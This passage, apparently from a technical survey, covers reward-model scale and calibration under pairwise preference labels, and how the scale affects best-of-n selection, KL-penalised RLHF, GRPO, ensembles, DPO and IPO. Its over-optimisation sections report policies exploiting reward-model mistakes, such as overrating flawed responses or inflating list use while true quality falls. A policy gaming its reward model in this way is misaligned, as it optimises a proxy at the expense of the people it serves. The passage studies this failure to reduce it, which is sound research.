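The two datasets with the highest connectivity gave better accuracy than the other two, but connectivity doesn't predict the order within either pair. HH-RLHF has higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, and SHP has the highest connectivity but lower accuracy than UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's higher accuracy to its larger gaps. But learned gaps also depend on training time and regularisation, and the test prompts were similar to the ones in UltraFeedback, which helped the model trained on it. Four datasets aren't enough to separate these explanations.

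### Classifying responses one at a time

Sun and colleagues argue that choosing the best of several responses only requires scores that rank them correctly, and propose a simpler method. They split each pair into two examples, one marked "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the mark from a single response. They use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

These scores have a different scale from Bradley–Terry scores. If raters compare only A and B and choose A 80% of the time, the classifier gives A log-odds of 1.39 and B log-odds of −1.39. The gap is 2.77, twice the Bradley–Terry gap.

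They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using embeddings from six versions of Gemma and Llama models. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with added noise that made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500 for each prompt, and the existing model scored that response. The classifiers generally did better, and their results worsened less as noise increased, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. These results support using a classifier to pick responses when labels are noisy, but not treating differences between its scores as log-odds of preference.

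### Comparing responses to different prompts

In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts improved the selected responses, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in score, so raters make fewer mistakes. With normally distributed score gaps and a sensitivity of 1, raters choose the better response 67% of the time if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and 78% if it is 2. Such comparisons would also remove the free constant for each prompt.

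Comparing answers to different prompts was easier for the simulated rater than it would be for people. A reward model gives every answer a score, so it can compare a tax answer with a poem as easily as it compares two tax answers. If people were half as sensitive to score gaps when the prompts differed, doubling the gaps would bring no improvement. Part of the simulated score difference between prompts may also be an arbitrary offset that the original reward model's training labels never determined.

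### More pairs or more labels per pair

With a fixed number of labels, developers can label many pairs once each or fewer pairs several times each. If a linear reward is correct and the pairs are a random sample, both plans give the same expected Fisher information. But using more pairs covers more directions in feature space and averages out preferences that the features don't capture.

Suppose the network treats a group of pairs as identical, but raters prefer one response with probability 0.95 in half of the pairs and 0.65 in the other half. Two labels on the same pair then have a correlation of 0.14. By the design-effect formula used for raters, 1,000 labels spread over 250 pairs carry about as much information as 700 labels on separate pairs.

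*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports a related result in document search. With a fixed number of labels, training on all the queries with one relevant passage each gave better results at the top of the ranking than training on a quarter of the queries with four passages each. But the extra labels were on different passages, so the experiment is closer to labelling more responses per prompt than to asking more raters about the same pair.

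In the MultiPref experiments described earlier, Kaufmann and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen label of the four for each pair. They found a gain from using agreement among the four workers, but this took four times as many labels, so it doesn't show that repeated labels are better than labels on new pairs.

Adding pairs also has limits. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set produced almost no gain. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the full mixture, beat the best earlier open model with 70 billion. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labelling, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Curation changed which pairs and labels were in the data, so the comparison reflects label quality rather than the value of second opinions.

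The best choice of pairs to label also depends on the budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that the Swiss InfoGain method gave the best labels for the money when budgets were tight, while Borda–Copeland gave stronger rankings when labels were almost unlimited.

Raters read less when they rank several responses at once. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise labels, whereas labeling six separate pairs would require reading twelve responses. InstructGPT's developers split rankings into pairs like this. The six labels aren't independent, but Zhu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate still converges when rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. With large samples, fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly is more precise than splitting rankings into pairs.

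Labelling new pairs is usually better for learning the order of responses, but repeating labels on the same pairs is better for learning the scale of the scores because it can reveal disagreement within a pair. With four labels per pair and a true preference probability of 0.8, about 59% of pairs get at least one vote on each side. For those pairs, the best-fitting score gap is finite even if the network memorises every pair.

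### Majority votes and soft labels

If five raters judge a pair and four prefer A, developers can record the majority's choice or use the share 0.8 as a soft label. The soft-label loss is the one Liu and colleagues use for graded answers, with the share of votes in place of the grade. In this example, it is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by 1.39. It equals the average of the losses for the five individual labels, so using soft labels has the same effect as keeping every vote.

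A majority vote discards the minority's labels. This makes the recorded label more accurate but widens the gap, even when the network pools many similar pairs. The table shows the gaps for five independent raters per pair.

| Probability that a rater prefers A | Gap from soft labels | Probability that the majority prefers A | Gap from majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.683 | 0.77 |
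| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.942 | 2.79 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.999 | 6.76 |

The gaps grow by factors of 1.9 to 2.3, so no single correction factor restores them all. With nine raters instead of five, the gaps would be even larger for the same responses and rater tastes.

Soft labels from a few raters can still push a flexible network towards infinite score gaps. When the true preference probability is 0.8, five raters agree unanimously on about a third of pairs, which makes the soft label 0 or 1. Adding half a vote to each side before computing the share would limit the gap after a 5–0 vote to 2.40.

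*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) makes labels soft without asking more raters. After each training step, it moves every label partway towards the probability that the reward model currently predicts. A pair that appears only once in the data therefore has less effect on the rewards. For a single pair whose reward gap starts at zero and is independent of other pairs, small steps lead to the same equation as weight decay, with $c$ equal to the label step size divided by the reward step size. The gap settles at 1.63 if the reward step size is ten times the label step size, and at 3.36 if it is 100 times. The method can prevent extreme rewards, but the softened labels contain no new information about how much raters disagree.

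### Checking calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each response. Among pairs where it predicts an 80% chance that a rater will choose one response, raters should choose that response about 80% of the time. Ranking accuracy can't test this, because multiplying every difference in score by ten changes the predicted probabilities but not which response ranks higher.

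A model that gives every pair a score gap of 10 and orders 75% of labels correctly predicts a probability above 0.9999 each time and has an average log loss of 2.50. Predicting 50% for every pair would lower the loss to 0.69. Shrinking all the model's gaps to $\log 3=1.10$ would lower it to 0.56 and leave accuracy at 75%. The reward layers that Pukdee and colleagues trained had average gaps of about 9 to 11 and accuracies of 74% to 82%, so they were probably far too confident, unless a few enormous gaps dominated the averages.

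The usual check is to fit a logistic regression to held-out labels, with the model's gap as the only input and no intercept. The slope estimates the factor by which to multiply the gaps to correct their size. In this invented example, it is about 0.2.

| Model's gap | Model's predicted probability | Share of raters who agree | Log-odds of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
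| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.88 | 1.99 |

Dividing every gap by five makes the model well calibrated here without changing the order of any responses. If the shares were 0.60, 0.80 and 0.82 instead, no single factor would work, and the curve would need correcting. A factor can also be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of prompt, so separate estimates for, say, coding and writing are useful.

Estimating the slope takes fewer labels than training the model. With 500 independent held-out labels on pairs where the model's gap is 5, a slope of 0.2 would have a standard error of about 0.02. If a handful of people supply all the labels, the standard error is larger and should be estimated by resampling raters. The corrected scale is in units of those raters' noise, so a new group of raters may need a different slope.

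One label per pair is enough for this average check, but the check misses errors that cancel out within a group. A model that predicts 0.7 for every pair in a group looks calibrated even if the true probability is 0.95 for half the pairs and 0.45 for the rest, because the average is still 0.7. Having two raters label each pair can reveal the error, since they would agree 58% of the time if every pair had a probability of 0.7 and 70% of the time with the mixture. About 60 pairs are enough to separate those rates by two standard errors.

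A project that can collect 10,000 labels could therefore use 9,000 for new training pairs and the other 1,000 for 200 held-out pairs with five raters each. The held-out pairs should use prompts that don't appear in the training data, because a network that has memorised its training labels will look well calibrated on them whatever the scale of its scores.

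## What an uncertain scale does to a trained policy

Doubling every gap between a reward model's scores is harmless in some uses but greatly changes the result in others. The table sorts the main uses by what they require. A policy here is a language model treated as a set of probabilities for its possible responses.

| Use | What must be right | Effect of doubling a reward | Effect of adding a constant for each prompt |
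|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of n responses to one prompt | Order | None | None |
| Training with a KL penalty | Size of the gaps | Same as halving λ | None |
| Training on rewards normalised within a prompt | Ratios of gaps within the prompt | None | None |
| Accepting responses above a fixed reward | Level and scale | Changes what passes | Changes what passes |
| Adding two rewards | Relative scale of the two | Doubles that reward's weight | None |
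| Taking the minimum or median of several reward models | Level and scale of each model | Can change the order | Can change the order |

### Choosing the best of n responses

Best-of-n selection samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Any change that preserves the order of the rewards also preserves the choice. Sun and colleagues' earlier argument that the correct order is enough relies on this fact. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

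In best-of-n sampling, the developer controls how strongly the rewards influence the output by choosing n, the number of responses to select from. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence between the selected responses and the model's ordinary ones. The bound is 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Because the scale of the rewards has no effect, best-of-n is attractive when labels from few raters leave that scale uncertain. Ranking mistakes still matter, and a larger n gives more chances to select a response that the reward model overrates.

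### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Write $q_0(y)$ for the starting model's probability of response $y$ to a given prompt, $q(y)$ for the trained policy's and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \lambda \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)},$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the starting model and λ is the KL coefficient. To find the best policy, define

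$$q^*(y) = \frac{q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \lambda\log\frac{q^*(y)}{q_0(y)} + \lambda\log Z$. Substituting it into the objective leaves $\lambda\log Z$ minus λ times the KL divergence of $q$ from $q^*$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, the objective is highest when $q = q^*$. For two responses,

$$\frac{q^*(A)}{q^*(B)} = \frac{q_0(A)}{q_0(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\lambda}.$$

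A prompt's free constant cancels in this ratio. The scale remains, but only divided by λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and raters choose A 80% of the time, so the true gap is 1.39. The table shows how often the trained policy gives A.

| λ | Gap underestimated by half | Correct gap | Gap overestimated twofold |
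|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

With λ = 1 and the correct gap, the policy gives A as often as raters choose it, 80% of the time. If the gap is twice the correct size, setting λ = 2 brings the rate back to 80%.

Overestimated gaps are more dangerous when the reward model is also wrong about something. Suppose the starting model gives a flawed response one time in 1,000, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 above all the others. With λ = 1, the trained policy gives the flawed response 13% of the time. If all the gaps double, this rises to 96%.

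A correct order of rewards is also not enough to determine the trained policy. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With λ = 1, the trained policy produces them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 have the same order but lead to 49%, 44% and 7%. No choice of λ turns one set of probabilities into the other, because changing λ scales all the gaps between rewards by the same factor. Sun and colleagues' argument therefore applies to choosing among responses but not to training with a KL penalty.

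### Normalising rewards within a prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt. In its original form, it replaces each reward with

$$\frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If raters were more erratic about tax answers than about poems, the score gaps between tax answers would be too small relative to those between poems, and the division would correct this without requiring an estimate of the difference.

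Normalisation also removes real differences in how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Suppose a group of eight contains four copies of response A and four of response B. The normalised rewards are +1 for A and −1 for B whether raters would choose A 51% of the time (a reward gap of 0.04) or 99% of the time (a gap of 4.6), so training favours A equally strongly in both cases. If the responses are equally good and the reward model makes small random errors, normalisation enlarges those errors to the same size as a real preference.

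Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient λ by that standard deviation. The penalty is therefore weaker for prompts with small reward gaps, where labels from a few raters provide the least evidence about which response is better. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this, but then the reward scale affects the trained policy again.

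### Thresholds, sums and ensembles

Whether a response passes a fixed acceptance threshold depends on its prompt's free constant. Keeping the best quarter of the responses to each prompt requires only their ranking, but it keeps bad responses when all of them are bad.

Adding rewards from separate models, say for helpfulness and safety, requires knowing their relative scale. Suppose A beats B on helpfulness with probability 0.80 and on safety with probability 0.25. The reward gaps between A and B are then 1.39 and −1.10, and their sum of 0.29 favours A. If the safety model's gaps are double what they should be, the sum is −0.81 and favours B, so even best-of-n selection between the two would choose B instead of A. Changing λ can't correct this, because it rescales both rewards together.

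Developers can tune the weights in the sum instead, but even correct Bradley–Terry gaps don't determine the right weights, because each gap is measured in units of the noise in its own labels. If raters agree almost unanimously about safety but often disagree about helpfulness, the safety gaps will be larger even if users care equally about both.

Normalising each reward separately before adding them can make the problem worse. Suppose response A is slightly more helpful than response B, with a gap of 0.04, but much less safe, with a gap of −4.6. In a group with only these two responses, the normalised rewards cancel exactly, so training no longer favours B. Adding the rewards first and then normalising the sum keeps the preference for B.

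An ensemble combines several reward models trained on the same labels, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that each model can add its own constant to all its rewards for a prompt, which makes a median or minimum across models meaningless. Suppose one model gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 0.5. Taking the lower reward for each response gives 0 and 0.5, so B wins. Adding 3 to both of the second model's rewards doesn't change its pairwise predictions, but the lower rewards become 2 and 1, so A wins.

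Their solution adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. This aligns the models' levels but not their scales, because rewards of 5 and −5 sum to zero just as 1 and −1 do. Adding a constant to all of one model's rewards doesn't change which response has the higher average across models, but rescaling them can. In the example, the average puts A ahead by 0.25, but tripling the second model's gaps puts B ahead by 0.25.

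### Direct preference optimisation on unanimous labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairwise labels without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse, treating $\lambda\log\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)}$ as the reward. The term $\lambda\log Z$ would be very hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the gaps. DPO thus takes advantage of the constant that pairwise labels leave undetermined. Its loss for one label is

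$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{q(y_w)}{q_0(y_w)} - \lambda\log\frac{q(y_l)}{q_0(y_l)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, so it again has no finite solution when a pair's labels are unanimous, as they always are with one label per pair. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy then never gives the rejected response, whatever the value of λ.

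They propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that a response is preferred instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. For one label, the loss is proportional to

$$\left(\log\frac{q(y_w)}{q_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{q(y_l)}{q_0(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2.$$

Under IPO, each label for A pulls the policy's log-odds, measured relative to the starting model, towards $1/(2\lambda)$, and each label for B pulls them towards $-1/(2\lambda)$. If a share $p$ of the labels favours A, the optimal relative log-odds are $(p - \tfrac12)/\lambda$. The table gives the probability of A for a starting model that is equally likely to give A or B. IPO's λ is set to a quarter of DPO's so that the two methods agree when the labels are close to evenly split.

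| Share of labels for A | DPO, λ = 1 | IPO, λ = 0.25 | DPO, λ = 10 | IPO, λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With λ = 10, DPO stays close to the starting model until the labels become unanimous, and then the starting model has no effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with three responses and one label per pair, all consistent with a single order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every λ they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when λ was large. They didn't test language models, where developers usually stop training long before DPO reaches its limit.

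*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which exaggerates close preferences and dampens clear ones. This is fair when each pair has one label, but a single label can't show whether a preference is close, so any method has to get that information from similar pairs or from more raters. With several labels per pair, IPO's effective target varies between pairs, as the table shows.

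Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why ordinary RLHF is less prone to this failure. Regularising the reward model or stopping its training early keeps the reward gaps finite, so λ still affects the policy. In the earlier calculation, 100 units of training on one label produced a gap of 4.57. With that gap and λ = 5, the policy would give the preferred response 71% of the time.

### Reward gaps and the speed of training

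The formula for the best policy describes where training ends if it runs long enough. Developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts, so the speed of training also matters. Razin and colleagues relate this speed to reward variance, the variance of the rewards that a policy's responses to a prompt receive. It equals half the average squared reward gap between two randomly sampled responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing every gap by 10 divides the variance by 100 and multiplies this lower bound by about 4.6.

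Rescaling all the rewards can undo a common factor, so Razin and colleagues normalised their reward models. After normalisation, reward models can still differ in how well they separate the responses the policy is likely to give, relative to the range of their rewards elsewhere. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still give all the likely responses almost the same reward.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. One training reward ordered responses exactly as the true reward did but separated them much less, with a variance of 0.11. Five learned reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. The true reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly ordered model than under less accurate ones. In the first two epochs,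 training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward directly.

Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures come from only a few models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign has little general meaning. The advantage of high variance can also be temporary, since with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

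High variance can also come from wrong gaps between reward scores. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest rise in its own reward, but this didn't lead to a higher true reward because its accuracy was low. Low reward variance is therefore a useful warning, but high variance doesn't show that a reward model is good.

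### Over-optimisation when labels are few or noisy

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward after the responses have stopped improving or begun to get worse. Researchers usually measure response quality with a larger "gold" reward model, since asking people to rate every response would be too expensive.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models on the same labels for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning seeds. On held-out pairs similar to the training data, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, especially at low λ.

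Ensembles reduced the problem. On a summarisation task, the sampled response that a single reward model scored highest beat the starting model's response 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models from different pretraining runs raised this to 90%. But an ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. On the helpfulness task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's responses after training with the ensemble. The T5 reward models were small by current standards, so these rates may not hold for larger models, but larger models trained on the same labels can also share mistakes.

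The more recent anchor-label study by Fang and colleagues compared selection with training. They trained one Bradley–Terry model on the share of raters who preferred each response and another on majority votes, which widen the gaps between scores. The two models did about equally well in best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning the gold score fell quickly under the majority-vote model. This would be expected if that model ranked responses adequately but set their scores too far apart. But if both runs used the same λ, the larger gaps alone weakened the penalty relative to the reward, and raising λ might have prevented the fall. The gold score also fell quickly under the Gaussian model without anchors, so majority voting can't be the only cause.

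Random labels affect the order and scale of rewards differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of reward models trained on graded answers, found that replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. In a Bradley–Terry model, the same noise would reduce a choice probability of 0.80 to 0.65 and shrink the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.62, or 45% of its original size. A probability of 0.95 would fall to 0.725, with a gap of 0.97, or 33% of the original. Both pairs would keep their order, but no single value of λ could restore both gaps.

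*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a much larger range of data, with up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels, either without noise or with Bradley–Terry noise. A single square-root-logarithmic formula fitted the results well across model sizes, noise settings and optimisation methods, which may help developers predict when further optimisation stops helping. However, in the noisy setting the simulated rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, so the amount of noise depends on the gold model's scale. Real raters' noise also varies between prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement, and that reward models tend to memorise the resulting errors.

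### When tuning λ is enough

If every reward gap is wrong by the same factor, developers can correct for the error by choosing λ by trial. They train policies at several values and keep the one with the best responses. They don't need to know the factor, because any policy that the right rewards produce at some λ is also available from the wrong rewards at another λ.

Tuning λ fails when the scale factor differs between prompts. Suppose raters choose the better response 80% of the time for both coding and writing, but the reward model's gaps for coding are twice as large as they should be. With λ = 1, the policy gives the better response 94% of the time for coding and 80% for writing. With λ = 2, the figures are 80% and 67%. A separate λ for each kind of prompt would correct this, provided the developer knows which prompts share a scale factor. It wouldn't help within a group where the reward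 model has memorised single labels and so gives a 60–40 preference the same gap as a 95–5 one.

Tuning λ also requires an evaluator other than the reward model, which will usually give the highest score to the policy with the lowest λ. A second model trained on the same labels may not be independent enough. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they evaluated their policies with a language model that wasn't trained on the preference data than when they used a larger reward model, even though the larger model was more accurate on held-out pairs than the reward models used to train the policies.

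If people are the judges, choosing λ also takes labels. If raters prefer one policy's responses to another's 55% of the time, it takes about 400 independent labels for that rate to be two standard errors above 50%. In the earlier example with a within-rater correlation of 0.05, five raters' labels were never equivalent to more than 100 independent ones. At that limit, the panel could only detect a preference of about 60% or more. A small panel can therefore rule out a very bad λ but can't tune it finely.
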